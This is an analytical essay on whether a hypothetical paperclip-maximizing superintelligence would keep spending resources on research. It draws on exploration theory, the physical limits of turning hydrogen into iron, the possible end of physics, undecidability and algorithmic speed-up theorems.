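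Even if quality has a maximum, the share of resources spent on testing can fall slowly as the number of cheesecakes *N* grows, if the best recipes are very rare. Suppose the chance that a random recipe comes within a fraction *x* of the maximum is proportional to *x*⁹ instead of *x*. The best number of trials then grows as *N*⁰·⁹, and the share for 10⁵⁰ cheesecakes is around 10⁻⁵, or ten thousand galaxies out of a billion. These figures assume blind trial and error. A superintelligence could learn from each recipe what similar ones would taste like, so it should need fewer trials if there is a maximum.

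### Agents that have to try everything

Theorists of machine learning have considered a stricter standard, which would require an agent to explore forever. An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as anything could from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that if a situation keeps recurring, the strongest kind of asymptotically optimal agent must respond to it with every plan a computer could carry out, infinitely often.

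To see why, imagine an agent that has tried some plan 99 times without success and never tries it again. There is a possible world that is exactly like its own so far, but in which the hundredth attempt would bring the greatest possible reward forever. The agent can't tell which of the two worlds it is in, and in the generous one it would fall short of the best forever. Since it has to do well in both, it has to try again, and the same argument applies after any number of failures. (The proof assumes that the agent's actual world doesn't offer it nearly perfect rewards forever, because then it would have no reason to look for anything better.)

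Some of the plans the AI has to try would destroy it. If it keeps having opportunities to destroy itself, each with at least some fixed chance of success, it will eventually do so. It can avoid this only if destroying itself becomes permanently impossible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position incapacitated, because an agent that can act freely in the real world will almost always have some way to destroy itself. As a child, one of these researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

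A paperclip maximizer has no reason to aim for asymptotic optimality, because it would lose far more paperclips by destroying itself than it could expect to gain from testing its least promising ideas. Cohen and colleagues contrast asymptotically optimal agents with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring, which they consider reasonable.

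They illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two buttons. One always gives half a point, and the other gives nothing until some unknown moment and a full point from then on. The agent thinks that moment is as likely never to come as to come. It gives each step's reward 10 percent less weight than the previous one's. At the start, the uncertain button is worth trying. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a point is only about 1 in 103, which is too low to justify giving up half a point for another try.

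This agent gives up so soon because it is impatient. An agent that didn't discount and had a trillion steps ahead of it would do well to explore for much longer, but it would still need only about forty attempts, trying the button again each time the elapsed time had roughly doubled.

Cohen and colleagues describe two agents, BayesExp and Inq, that explore forever but do so less and less often. Each explores only when it expects to learn enough, and it has a finite amount of information to gain about its world. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that an agent must devote a large share of its resources to research forever, even if it accepted the standard.

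### When the environment keeps changing

The uncertain button is hard to give up on because it may start working later. More generally, if the world changes, old results go out of date and the agent has reason to repeat tests. Simple rules for exploring can fail badly in a changing world. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that explores at random, with a probability that falls as 1/*t*, may never discover events that become increasingly rare.

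When a change reverses which of two methods is better, the agent has to compare them again, just as it would if a new rival arrived. The relevant horizon is then the time until the next reversal. If reversals come every 2 × 10¹² units on average, testing permanently takes up about a millionth of production. If they come every 200 units, it permanently takes up about 9 percent, according to Colton's exact formula.

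However, the agent needs these repeated tests only if it can't predict the changes. The laws of physics appear to stay the same from place to place and over time. Ores run out, stars age, and each new galaxy is somewhat different from the last, but an agent that has studied enough stars can look up what to do with the next one. If it still needs to test something on arrival, it will often be choosing between settings it already knows, much as a factory calibrates a machine. This kind of research could go on forever without leading to any new science.

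### Is boredom a form of optimal search?

Some people think that the mathematics of exploration refutes Yudkowsky's forecast that the agent would spend less and less time thinking. Tim Tyler, who often criticizes Yudkowsky on LessWrong, argues that boredom is a universal instrumental value, meaning that it is useful to almost any agent with a goal. He says that agents commonly fail by getting stuck doing the same thing, and that an agent that has to do science and build spaceships will learn to avoid this. In his example, an agent that mines gold would never tire of digging holes, but it would tire of research that wasn't useful.

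Tyler and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they use the word "boredom" differently. Yudkowsky means the human taste for novelty for its own sake, while Tyler means the tendency of any efficient searcher to avoid repeating itself while most options are unexplored. Such an agent would act bored whether or not it felt anything. The results above support Tyler about this early period, but they also suggest that the behavior fades as fewer options remain unexplored. Tyler accepts that this happens in Yudkowsky's example, though he thinks the example is a special case.

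He also argues that exploration would take a very long time to finish. An agent that wants to expand through the galaxy has to learn how, which requires experiments on a similarly large scale. This is a good reason to expect exploration to last a long time, but it doesn't show that exploration would take up much of the agent's resources. A single probe on a journey of a hundred thousand years is a very long experiment that uses almost none of them. His gold miner also seems to count against him, since Yudkowsky expects the agent to give up unprofitable research.

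Another critic on the forum says that fruit flies and coast guards both search using Lévy flights, which combine many short moves with an occasional very long one. The critic argues that if this pattern is mathematically optimal, then boredom approximates the best way of exploring, and a superintelligence would have a better approximation and so a better kind of boredom.

Even if the pattern is the best way to search, that doesn't mean the agent should always be searching. A coast guard stops once it has found the boat, while a fruit fly keeps searching because it will be hungry again tomorrow. A paperclip maximizer looking for the best way to bend wire is like the coast guard, because once it has the answer it can use it everywhere. It would be like the fly only if it kept needing new answers.

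One reply to this critic points to games, where players of middling strength use a wide variety of strategies but perfect play tends to leave only a few. People who compete to finish video games as fast as possible show great ingenuity in finding the fastest route, but after that they only have to repeat it. The critic accepts that some games are like this but doubts that any single strategy is best for the whole universe, partly because there might always be more useful mathematics to do. A game's rules are fixed and its best possible score is usually limited, so the comparison works only if the same is true of making paperclips.

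## How much conversion technology and physics have left to give

If physics limits how many paperclips an agent can make from the matter within its reach, then making paperclips has a best possible score. Bostrom calls a civilization technologically mature when it has nearly every capability that physics allows. An agent whose conversion technology hasn't reached that point still has a shortfall. If a perfect method would make 100 paperclips from a lump of matter and the agent makes 90, its shortfall is 10 percent.

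Bostrom thinks a civilization that keeps working towards technological maturity will reach it. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, which traces the idea to *The Future of Humanity* and two of his later works, states the hypothesis that if scientific and technological work does not cease, it will eventually produce every capability that the laws of physics allow. Since the hypothesis assumes that research continues, it can't show that a paperclip maximizer would keep doing research. Such an agent would probably never reach maturity in every field, because it cares only about how far its ability to make paperclips falls short of what is possible, and has no use for better perfume, for example.

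The shortfall limits how much research can be worthwhile. Suppose the agent has an amount *M* of matter left, and a perfect method would turn all of it into paperclips. With a shortfall of *s*, its present method yields (1 − *s*)*M*. If the agent uses up a fraction *f* of the matter on research, and the research succeeds completely, it gets (1 − *f*)*M*. The research can therefore increase the yield only if *f* is less than *s*. An agent with a shortfall of 10 percent should never use more than a tenth of its remaining matter on closing the gap, and one with a shortfall of one part in a million should never use more than a millionth.

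### The ceiling for iron paperclips

Paperclips are made of steel, which is nearly all iron, and iron is scarce. It makes up about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, while hydrogen and helium make up about 98 percent. An agent that could only mine iron would leave almost all matter unused. But massive stars turn hydrogen into iron through several stages of nuclear fusion, and in principle an agent could do the same.

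The energy released by fusion comes from mass. Fifty-six hydrogen atoms weigh 56.44 atomic mass units, and the iron atom they can form weighs 55.93. The loss is 0.9 percent, so a kilogram of hydrogen could become 991 grams of iron. Most of that loss occurs when hydrogen fuses into helium, so fusing helium into iron would lose only about 0.2 percent.

Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen all the way to iron releases about 8 × 10¹⁴ joules, which is more than enough energy to power the conversion. Lifting a kilogram of matter out of the Sun takes less than a thousandth of that, and steelmaking takes less than a millionth. So nearly all ordinary matter is usable in principle, and each kilogram of it could yield at most about 0.99 kilograms of paperclips.

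An agent that has learned to fuse hydrogen into iron on a large scale can make several hundred times as many paperclips as it could by mining. After that, there is little left to gain. If its process already uses 90 percent of the matter, a perfect one would yield only 11 percent more paperclips (1/0.9 times as many). At 99 percent, the gain would be only 1 percent.

The 90 percent has to cover the whole chain of production. An agent that reaches 90 percent of the galaxies it could reach, collects 90 percent of the matter in each, and converts 90 percent of what it collects uses only 73 percent of the total, so it could still make 37 percent more paperclips. It would also have to keep its paperclips from being destroyed, since Yudkowsky's version of the agent counts the seconds each one exists. The ceiling also assumes a paperclip has a fixed weight. If the agent's goal allowed smaller and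 smaller paperclips, it would have much more to discover.

### What dark matter would change

This ceiling applies only to ordinary matter. Astronomers infer that the universe also contains about five times as much dark matter, though nobody knows what it consists of. If new physics made it possible to turn dark matter into iron, the agent could make about six times as many paperclips. An agent that had reached 90 percent of the old ceiling would then be at only 15 percent of the new one.

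Even a small chance of this would justify a lot of research. Let *q* be the probability that research would reveal a way to use all the dark matter. If the agent spends a fraction *f* of its resources to find out, it expects to make (1 − *f*)(1 + 5*q*) times as many paperclips as it would without the research. That is an improvement as long as *f* is less than 5*q*/(1 + 5*q*). If *q* is one in a thousand, the agent should be willing to spend up to half a percent of everything it has, or five million galaxies out of a billion. If *q* is one in ten, it should be willing to spend up to a third. (It would spend less if the answer took less to find.)

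There is a serious obstacle, however. An iron atom of the usual kind contains 56 protons and neutrons, and no experiment has ever seen a process that changes the total number of protons and neutrons, counting each antiproton and antineutron as minus one. Unless dark matter contains something equivalent, the agent would need a way to break this rule. There is some reason to think that one exists, because the universe holds far more matter than antimatter. As Wolchover (2026), in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, points out, the Standard Model, the set of equations for the 25 known elementary particles, does not explain this imbalance. Something in the early universe may have made protons and neutrons without making their opposites. (An agent content with antimatter paperclips could use a process that made both, if it kept the two kinds apart.)

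Dark matter gives the agent a reason to do one very large research project, to find out whether it can be converted into usable energy. If it can't, the project ends. If it can, the agent would go back to engineering until it had perfected the new process, and would then be close to a ceiling again. Research would keep a large share of the agent's resources permanently only if the agent kept making discoveries of this size in physics.

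### Three ways in which physics could end

People who say that physics is coming to an end may mean any of the following:

- Physicists have found the final laws of nature, or soon will.
- The laws we already know are enough for all engineering, whatever lies beneath them.
- Further discoveries would cost more than they return.

Having found the final laws of physics is easily confused with having good reason to stop looking for them, but the two have different consequences for a paperclip maximizer. It could have good reason to stop while the final laws were still unknown, because it might have no use for them or be unable to find them with a reasonable amount of resources.

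Stephen Hawking made the best-known forecast about final laws in his 1980 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, where he asked whether the end was in sight for theoretical physics. He suggested that we might have a complete and unified theory of all physical interactions by 2000, though Johnston (2018), in *Hawking on the end of theoretical physics*, sums up his answer as "maybe". White (2002) writes in *The End of Physics?* that the end looked no closer ten years after the lecture, but that Hawking was still predicting it.

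The physicist Steven Weinberg gave a reason to expect such an end in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992). If you keep asking why things are as they are, the explanations from different sciences converge on the same few principles. Chemistry, for example, rests on atomic physics, which rests on particle physics. Weinberg took this convergence as a sign that the explanations have a common starting point. *Theories of Everything* (2012) discusses a related view, that science has progressed faster and faster since the seventeenth century and will run out of discoveries, much as explorers ran out of new lands. The journalist John Horgan went further in *The End of Science* (1996), arguing that scientists had already made the greatest discoveries and that what remained was mostly detail or untestable speculation.

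Since then, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometer particle accelerator near Geneva, has found the Higgs boson, the last missing piece of the Standard Model, but no particles or forces beyond that model. Many physicists had expected more. Wolchover thinks we may already have all the evidence we can get about nature's fundamental laws. If so, physics could end without finding the final laws.

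### Whether the known laws are enough

The claim that known laws suffice for engineering is more useful to a paperclip maximizer. The physicist Sean Carroll defends a similar claim in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). He combines the Standard Model with Einstein's theory of gravity into what he calls the Core Theory, and argues that it will remain accurate for everyday matter whatever physicists discover later.

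His argument depends on effective field theories, which describe what happens up to some energy without requiring knowledge of what happens above it. Each theory has a stated range where it applies. Once experimenters have tested it throughout that range, later discoveries should affect it only outside the range.

An undiscovered particle could affect the atoms in a steel wire only by interacting with their electrons, protons or neutrons. In quantum field theory, if a particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle can collide and produce that particle, with a probability that physicists can calculate. Physicists have carried out enormous numbers of these collisions, so any particle they missed must be too heavy to produce, too short-lived to matter, or too weakly connected to ordinary matter to affect the wire. By similar reasoning, any undiscovered force must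 be very weak or have a very short range.

Carroll adds that the last fundamental discovery used in technology was arguably the pion, a particle discovered in 1947. Since then, engineers have made transistors, lasers and solar cells far better without needing any particle discovered later. *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) makes the same point about bridges, which engineers can build without studying quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds protons together.

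The processes in the iron calculation fall well within the tested range. Stars make iron at temperatures of a few billion degrees, where a typical particle has less than a millionth of the energy of one in the LHC. The agent would have a lot of engineering to do, but it probably wouldn't need new laws of physics.

Carroll acknowledges that the argument has loopholes. It assumes that quantum field theory is the right framework, so its guarantee would fail if the theory failed in some ordinary setting. It also covers only the matter we are made of, not dark matter. It therefore supports the ceiling for ordinary matter but doesn't rule out a discovery about dark matter that would multiply output sixfold.

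### What further discoveries would cost

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that science will never be complete but will become increasingly expensive. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first. To go further, they need higher energies, lower temperatures or more sensitive instruments, and each step is harder than the last. On his account, the number of first-rate discoveries grows only as the logarithm of the resources spent on them, so each new discovery requires some fixed multiple of the resources needed for the one before.

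If this is right, even an agent with vast resources will make only a modest number of further discoveries. Suppose it has 10⁵⁰ kilograms of matter, or about a billion galaxies' worth. The next discovery uses up 10⁸ kilograms, each later one uses up ten times as much as the one before, and each improves production by one part in a million. The agent should stop after about 37 more discoveries, because the thirty-seventh uses up 10⁴⁴ kilograms, which is as much as it gains. The whole program would use up roughly a millionth of the agent's resources, but this is still the mass of a thousand galaxies, which makes the program far larger than all the science humans have ever done.

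Particle physics fits Rescher's description quite well. Wolchover reports that the proposed successor to the LHC would have a 91-kilometer tunnel and reach about seven times the energy, but its most powerful collisions would come only towards the end of the century. An American plan to collide muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron, would take about 30 years and cost $10 billion to $20 billion. Neither machine is guaranteed to lead to a discovery, since new particles could be up to a million billion times heavier than any the LHC can produce directly.

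That is a strong reason for a government to hesitate, but a paperclip maximizer plans over a much longer period. Present technology accelerates particles at about 30 million volts per meter. At that rate, reaching energies a million billion times higher would take two straight accelerators, each about 24,000 light-years long, which together might weigh less than Mars. An agent with a billion galaxies could build them and later turn the material into paperclips. Operating them might be a bigger problem, because the chance that two particles collide in an interesting way typically falls with the square of their energy. The machine might therefore need 10³⁰ times as many near misses for each useful collision.

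So the rising cost of human research doesn't show that a paperclip maximizer would soon give up on fundamental physics. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to use dark matter, it should be willing to run experiments that no government would consider funding. It has good reason to give up only when it has run the experiments its resources allow and thinks a useful surprise is very unlikely.

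### How far to trust a ceiling

Physicists have wrongly announced the end of fundamental discovery before. In an 1894 address, Albert Michelson, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought it probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established". Within three years, physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron. Michelson did say in *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science* that it is never safe to rule out further marvels. But in a book published in 1903, two years before Einstein published special relativity, he called the chance that new discoveries would replace the established laws "exceedingly remote".

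A paperclip maximizer in 1894 could have used the physics of the day to estimate the maximum number of paperclips it could ever make. Chemists believed that one element could never turn into another, so the agent would have concluded that it could use only the iron that already existed. Its estimate would have been too low by a factor of several hundred. If it had cut its research because of that estimate, it would have missed nearly all the paperclips it could have made.

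This objection applies fully to an agent that wants only engineering, because the mistake would have directly affected production. But there were signs in 1894 that something large was missing. Nobody could explain how the Sun had shone for as long as geologists thought the Earth had existed, and the answer turned out to be nuclear fusion. Today's unexplained facts mostly concern dark matter, the early universe and the insides of black holes, which have little to do with making iron. That makes a repeat less likely, though it is hard to say how much less. An agent should assign some probability to discoveries it can't yet describe, and lower it as more experiments produce nothing new.

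Michelson's advice on how to look for exceptions has held up better than his forecast. He thought future discoveries would come from very precise measurement, and gave the example of argon, which Lord Rayleigh discovered by following up a small discrepancy in the weight of nitrogen. A paperclip maximizer could do this with fairly little extra effort, because it would already be running countless furnaces and reactors and could check whether any of them departed from the known laws.

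### What follows from the laws and what doesn't

Knowing the laws of physics also does not tell us everything they imply. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in "More Is Different" (1972) that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean we can reconstruct the universe from them. Large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody would guess from studying a few, and each level of complexity needs research as fundamental as any other.

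Physicists had known the equations governing electrons and nuclei since the 1920s, but nobody deduced from them that certain ceramics would carry electricity without resistance at temperatures far above those of earlier superconductors. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found the first of these high-temperature superconductors by experiment in 1986.

*Quantum field theories with many fields* accepts that more is different "but only because our computers will never be big enough". A handful of matter contains around 10²³ particles, and no computer could simulate them all from first principles. A superintelligence would face the same difficulty, but it would have much better approximations and could always make a sample and measure it.

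Anderson's argument is the best reason to expect a long period of research even if the agent never needs another physical law. The agent would have to find good alloys, furnaces, reactors and ways of taking stars apart, and it could not simply derive them from known equations. That may add greatly to the amount of research, especially at the beginning, but no new alloy can get more than 991 grams of iron from a kilogram of hydrogen. As the agent's yield approaches that limit, the share of resources worth spending on new alloys has to shrink.

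Arguments from Gödel's theorem are less relevant to the agent. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms of the usual kind that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. The physicist Freeman Dyson hoped that the physical world was similarly inexhaustible, and wrote in "Time Without End" (1979) that there will always be new things happening and new worlds to explore.

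In *Godel and the End of Physics*, Hawking (2002) similarly gave up the expectation of a final theory in a finite number of statements. A physical theory is a model that somebody inside the universe has to write down, so in a sense it describes itself, and Gödel used self-reference to produce unprovable statements. Gravity also limits how detailed a model can be, because storing information takes energy, energy has mass, and too much mass in one place collapses into a black hole. Hawking added that he was now glad the search for understanding would never end.

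This is an analogy rather than a proof, as Hawking's wording ("very reminiscent") suggests. Even if he is right, it makes little difference to an agent that values knowledge only for its uses. In the same lecture, he judged the Standard Model adequate for all practical purposes for at least the next hundred years. He also gave an example that shows how little unprovability may matter in practice. The Goldbach conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and there might be no proof that settles it for all numbers. But anyone with a particular number of wooden blocks can find out whether they divide into two prime piles by trying every division, and an agent only ever deals with particular numbers.

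Dyson's endless supply of new worlds is likewise compatible with a taper, because a paperclip maximizer needs to know only how to dismantle them.

### A limit on surprise

A mathematical result also suggests that the agent would eventually run out of things to learn about its world. Ray Solomonoff proved that an ideal predictor makes only a limited total error if its world follows computable rules.

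Suppose the predictor sees a stream of ones and zeros, and before each digit it gives a probability that the digit will be a 1. The true probabilities come from some computer program, and the world's complexity, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces them. The predictor begins by considering every possible program. It gives a program of length *L* a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so that simpler programs count for more, and then adjusts the weights as digits arrive. If *p*ₜ is the predictor's probability at step *t* and *q*ₜ is the true one, then

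expected value of Σₜ (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)² ≤ *K* ln 2 / 2

The sum runs over all future time, but if *K* is 10,000 bits (a little over a kilobyte), it can't exceed about 3,466. An error of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, so on average the predictor can be that far wrong no more than about 14,000 times.

The true program starts with a weight of at least about 2⁻ᴷ. Whenever the predictor's probability differs from the true one, the true program predicts better on average and gains weight. But no program's weight can exceed 1, so the true program's weight can double only about *K* times. Large errors use up these doublings, so the predictor can't keep making them.

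Nobody knows *K* for our universe. Hawking notes that the Standard Model depends on 24 numbers that physicists have to measure, and those numbers and the equations might take up only a few thousand bits. If *K* also has to include the position of every star, it is far larger. The bound also doesn't restrict when the errors occur. The laws might change on some date a billion years from now, and a short program could specify that date. No real machine could consider every possible program, so actual agents can only approximate Solomonoff's predictor.

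Most importantly, good predictions do not guarantee good actions. Solomonoff's bound applies to predictions of what the agent will see given the actions it actually takes. Rothschild's shopkeeper, who settles on the wrong price forever, can become excellent at predicting sales at that price and still never learn that another would have earned more. Even an agent that knows exactly what every action would lead to may have trouble finding a good one. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict perfectly what the board will look like after a given move, but people have spent centuries looking for better moves. So although the bound limits research into how the world works, an agent can keep researching what to do long after the world has stopped surprising it.

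### How quickly an AI could work through the rest

Even a limited number of questions could occupy the agent for most of its existence if it answered them slowly. AI's recent progress in theoretical physics suggests that it would be quick, at least with questions it can answer by calculation. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao et al., 2025) tested AI models on 57 new problems and found that those at research level remained mostly unsolved. By March 2026, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz had supervised Anthropic's model Claude through a whole research calculation. He reports in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) that the work led to a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year.

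Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, then collected 50 unpublished problems that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. In September, one of the organizers presented preliminary results in which leading models could solve about 60 percent of the problems (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). In the published test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of about $2.33 per problem. The graders had at first marked several of its correct answers wrong because of mistakes in the experts' own solutions. At that price, a million such problems would cost less than $2.5 million.

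Chandra and colleagues describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, which require applying known techniques to a new case. They say that autonomous AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics and lack physicists' sense of which problems are interesting. The one problem that defeated every model asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, which is a little like working out a law from data, but it is only one problem, and its solution involves some play on the terms of the question. The test is therefore weak evidence about how soon an AI could discover new laws. It is better evidence about engineering, since an agent designing a furnace mostly needs to apply known physics to a new case and can choose problems by how many paperclips are at stake.

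AI has also solved deeper problems, but the solutions don't necessarily have practical value. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof that quantum chromodynamics exists as a mathematically consistent theory. Quantum chromodynamics is one of the Yang–Mills theories, which describe every force except gravity. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found the original formal theorem slightly too weak to establish the claim, but the proof passed the stronger tests they devised. Physicists had been using the theory successfully for decades, so a paperclip maximizer would have gained almost nothing directly from the proof. 4gravitons (2026), in *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on a former physicist's blog, suggests that the proof could help indirectly, because once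 a part of physics has exact axioms, a computer can check proofs about it, which makes it much easier to train an AI in it.

Such an AI might settle some disputes about quantum gravity, such as whether one of the rival theories can describe a world like ours. But 4gravitons points out that mathematics alone can't show which theory is correct, so physicists will eventually need experiments. In November 2026, a paper announced a quantum theory of gravity and credited GPT-6 Astra with help. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, replied that the paper doesn't come close to establishing one, because it avoids or assumes away the problems that stalled the same approach in the 1980s.

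Experiments would therefore probably take the agent longer than theory. It could build a collider much faster than we can, but a particle would still need at least 24,000 years to travel 24,000 light-years. Most useful experiments would be far smaller, since they would concern furnaces and alloys. Even if all the experiments worth doing took a million years, that would be only 0.1% of a billion years of production.

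## Whether useful mathematics runs out

An agent that knew all the physics it needed would still have to work out how to use it. It might want the shortest route past a thousand stars, the best schedule for a factory or a faster way to simulate a reactor. These are mathematical problems, and there are enough hard ones that an agent could work on them forever if it had a reason to continue.

Logan Zoellner, the critic who compared boredom to the search patterns of fruit flies, thinks an AI trying to fill the universe with paperclips would never run out of useful mathematics. In a 2022 exchange on LessWrong, Zoellner pointed to a list of "undecidable" problems, which no computer program can solve in general, and argued that if any of them matters to the AI's goal, the AI has an infinite supply of interesting mathematics to work on. The essayist Gwern, whose *Complexity No Bar to AI* disputes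 that hard problems limit AI, doubted that such problems would come up often enough to matter.

### What undecidability means

A problem in this sense is an infinite family of questions with the same form, such as "Will this program ever stop running?" asked of every possible program. It is decidable if a single program can correctly answer every question in the family. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this example, known as the halting problem, is undecidable.

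Suppose some program, H, could tell whether any program would stop on a given input. Then a programmer could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong about D.

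Every program either stops or runs forever, so the question of whether it stops always has an answer, and people can sometimes find it. The LessWrong question *implication of uncomputable problems* gives the example of the Busy Beaver problem, which asks how long a program of a given size can run before it stops. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the answer for the simplest kind of computer with five internal states is 47,176,870 steps. With six states, the number is larger than the number of particles in the universe. But any fixed method that never gives a wrong answer must fail to answer for infinitely many programs. If it failed for only finitely many, somebody could add those answers as a list and get a method that settles every case, which is impossible. Anyone who wanted to settle every case would therefore keep needing new ideas forever.

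Undecidability also arises easily. The halting problem applies to any system that can carry out every possible computation, and *Gödel's Legacy* mentions that the video game Pokémon Yellow and CSS, a language for styling web pages, can do this. A network of factories surely could too, so Zoellner is probably right that undecidable problems bear on making paperclips in some way.

Gwern replies that the agent never has to solve the whole family. It meets only a finite number of cases, and it can often avoid the hard ones. For example, if it needs a factory's control program to finish each calculation within a second, it can write the program in a language where every loop has a preset limit, or add a timer that triggers a safe default. It doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program would stop. Since nobody can solve that general problem, an agent that understands Turing's proof has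 no reason to try.

That seems right about undecidability, but decidable problems can still be hard. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ different round trips through 60 stars, nearly as many as atoms in the observable universe. A program could find the shortest by checking them all, so the problem is decidable, but no computer could ever finish checking. An agent might therefore keep looking for better ways to solve finite problems long after it had stopped working on the halting problem.

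### Whether perfect play is always simple

Gwern also made the comparison with games, where perfect play tends to leave only a few strategies. Computers have produced tables of perfect play for chess endings with only a few pieces left, including a win that takes 262 moves. Even grandmasters can't explain the moves, but a player with the table only has to look up the next one. Gwern adds that designers of online games keep changing the rules to keep players from all settling on the same winning strategy, whereas the laws of physics don't change.

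Zoellner agreed that perfect play is boring in tic-tac-toe and checkers, and probably in Go. But Zoellner thought it might stay interesting in a Busy Beaver contest, where players try to write the longest-running program that eventually stops, or in Mao and Calvinball, where players make up rules as they play. Zoellner conceded that a paperclip maximizer would be much less interesting if physics allowed a shortcut, such as a way to trigger a change in empty space that spread at the speed of light and left densely packed paperclips behind it.

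Returns to research can diminish even if mathematics never runs out, because a limit on the agent's score is enough. In a Busy Beaver contest, no computable function bounds the score as programs get longer, so a new idea can always be worth more than all the previous ones together. The yield of iron from hydrogen does have a limit, and an agent close to it can know that it has little left to gain without knowing what the perfect factory looks like. Mao and Calvinball stay interesting for a different reason, because their rules keep changing.

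In the short story *The Last Paperclip*, Zoellner tries to make the best case that a superintelligence with any goal would at least be interesting. The story's paperclip maximizer spreads across billions of light-years, and its parts keep disagreeing about the best design for a probe because that is "an unanswerable question". This is partly right, since no program can find the shortest program for every job, for example, and so the agent may never be sure that its probes' software is as compact as it could be. But if the software takes up one gram of a million-tonne probe, a shorter version would save at most a trillionth of the probe's mass. The last probe in the story loses only a few atoms when it turns itself into paperclips, so a better design could hardly have saved more than those atoms at that stage.

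### Algorithms that can always be improved

A theorem that the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 would have fit Zoellner's argument better. It shows that some decidable problems have no fastest program. For one such problem, if a program solves it in *T* steps, another solves it in at most log₂ *T* steps, except on a finite number of inputs. Where the first takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the second takes at most 1,000. The second program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end.

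Blum designed the problem for this purpose. He defined it by going through a list of all programs and, for each one that is too quick, making the right answer differ from that program's answer on some input. The obvious way to solve the problem is to simulate the programs on the list, and the early ones take longest because they have the largest time allowances. A solver with a table recording what happens to the first hundred programs can skip simulating them. One with a table for the first two hundred is far faster still on large inputs, and there is always a longer table. No general procedure can compile these tables, so each improvement may require a new discovery.

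Zoellner needs endless progress of this kind, but the exceptions, though finite in number, might include every input the agent will ever meet. An agent with finite resources can only meet inputs up to a certain size, and for any finite set of inputs, some program has the shortest total running time. Also, nobody has shown that any engineering problem has Blum's unlimited speed-up.

A milder version of this does occur in matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing time in simulations and AI systems. Matrices here are square grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ operations for grids with *n* rows, and since 1969 researchers have found methods with smaller and smaller exponents. Many of these methods apply one fixed scheme repeatedly to smaller blocks. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1982 that for any method in a large class of this kind,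 there is another with a smaller exponent. The improvements can therefore continue forever, but OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exponent can't go below 9/4.

Many experts had expected the limit to be 2, which would mean that computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). For matrices with a million rows, and leaving constants aside, lowering the exponent from the previous best of about 2.37 to 9/4 cuts the number of operations by a factor of about five. Lowering it from 9/4 to 2 would have cut the number by a further factor of 32, but the proof rules that out. Researchers could keep finding exponents closer to 9/4 forever, but each improvement would soon save almost nothing.

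### One program that does as well as any other

There is also a theorem that seems to make all research on algorithms unnecessary. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method, now called universal search, for solving any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs every possible program at once, giving each *L*-bit program about 2⁻ᴸ of the available time, and checks their outputs until one is correct.

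If some program of length *L* would find and check the answer in *t* steps, universal search finds it in roughly 2ᴸ × *t* steps. The factor 2ᴸ stays the same however large the problem gets. The agent could therefore start with an algorithm that no other beats by more than a constant factor, without knowing anything about the problem.

Marcus Hutter extended the idea in 2002 to every well-defined problem. Hutter's program spends part of its time searching for proofs that other programs solve the problem within a given time limit, and switches to the program with the lowest proven limit. After a fixed start-up period, it takes at most about five times as long as any program whose correctness and speed can be proved, if the time limit is quick to calculate. This is compatible with Blum's theorem because the faster programs for Blum's problem eventually include some that have no such proof.

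This reply is weakened by the enormous constants involved. If the best program is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text, universal search may take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) times as long as that program. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. With that many operations, universal search could find programs of up to about 400 bits, or fifty characters. Hutter's start-up period is worse, because it grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and proofs are usually much longer than programs.

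So universal search doesn't show that the agent could skip the research. Human mathematicians found efficient algorithms without trying 10³⁰¹ alternatives, and research that replaces blind search is very valuable. Both theorems are about sufficiently large problems, while the agent's problems have to fit into its part of the universe.

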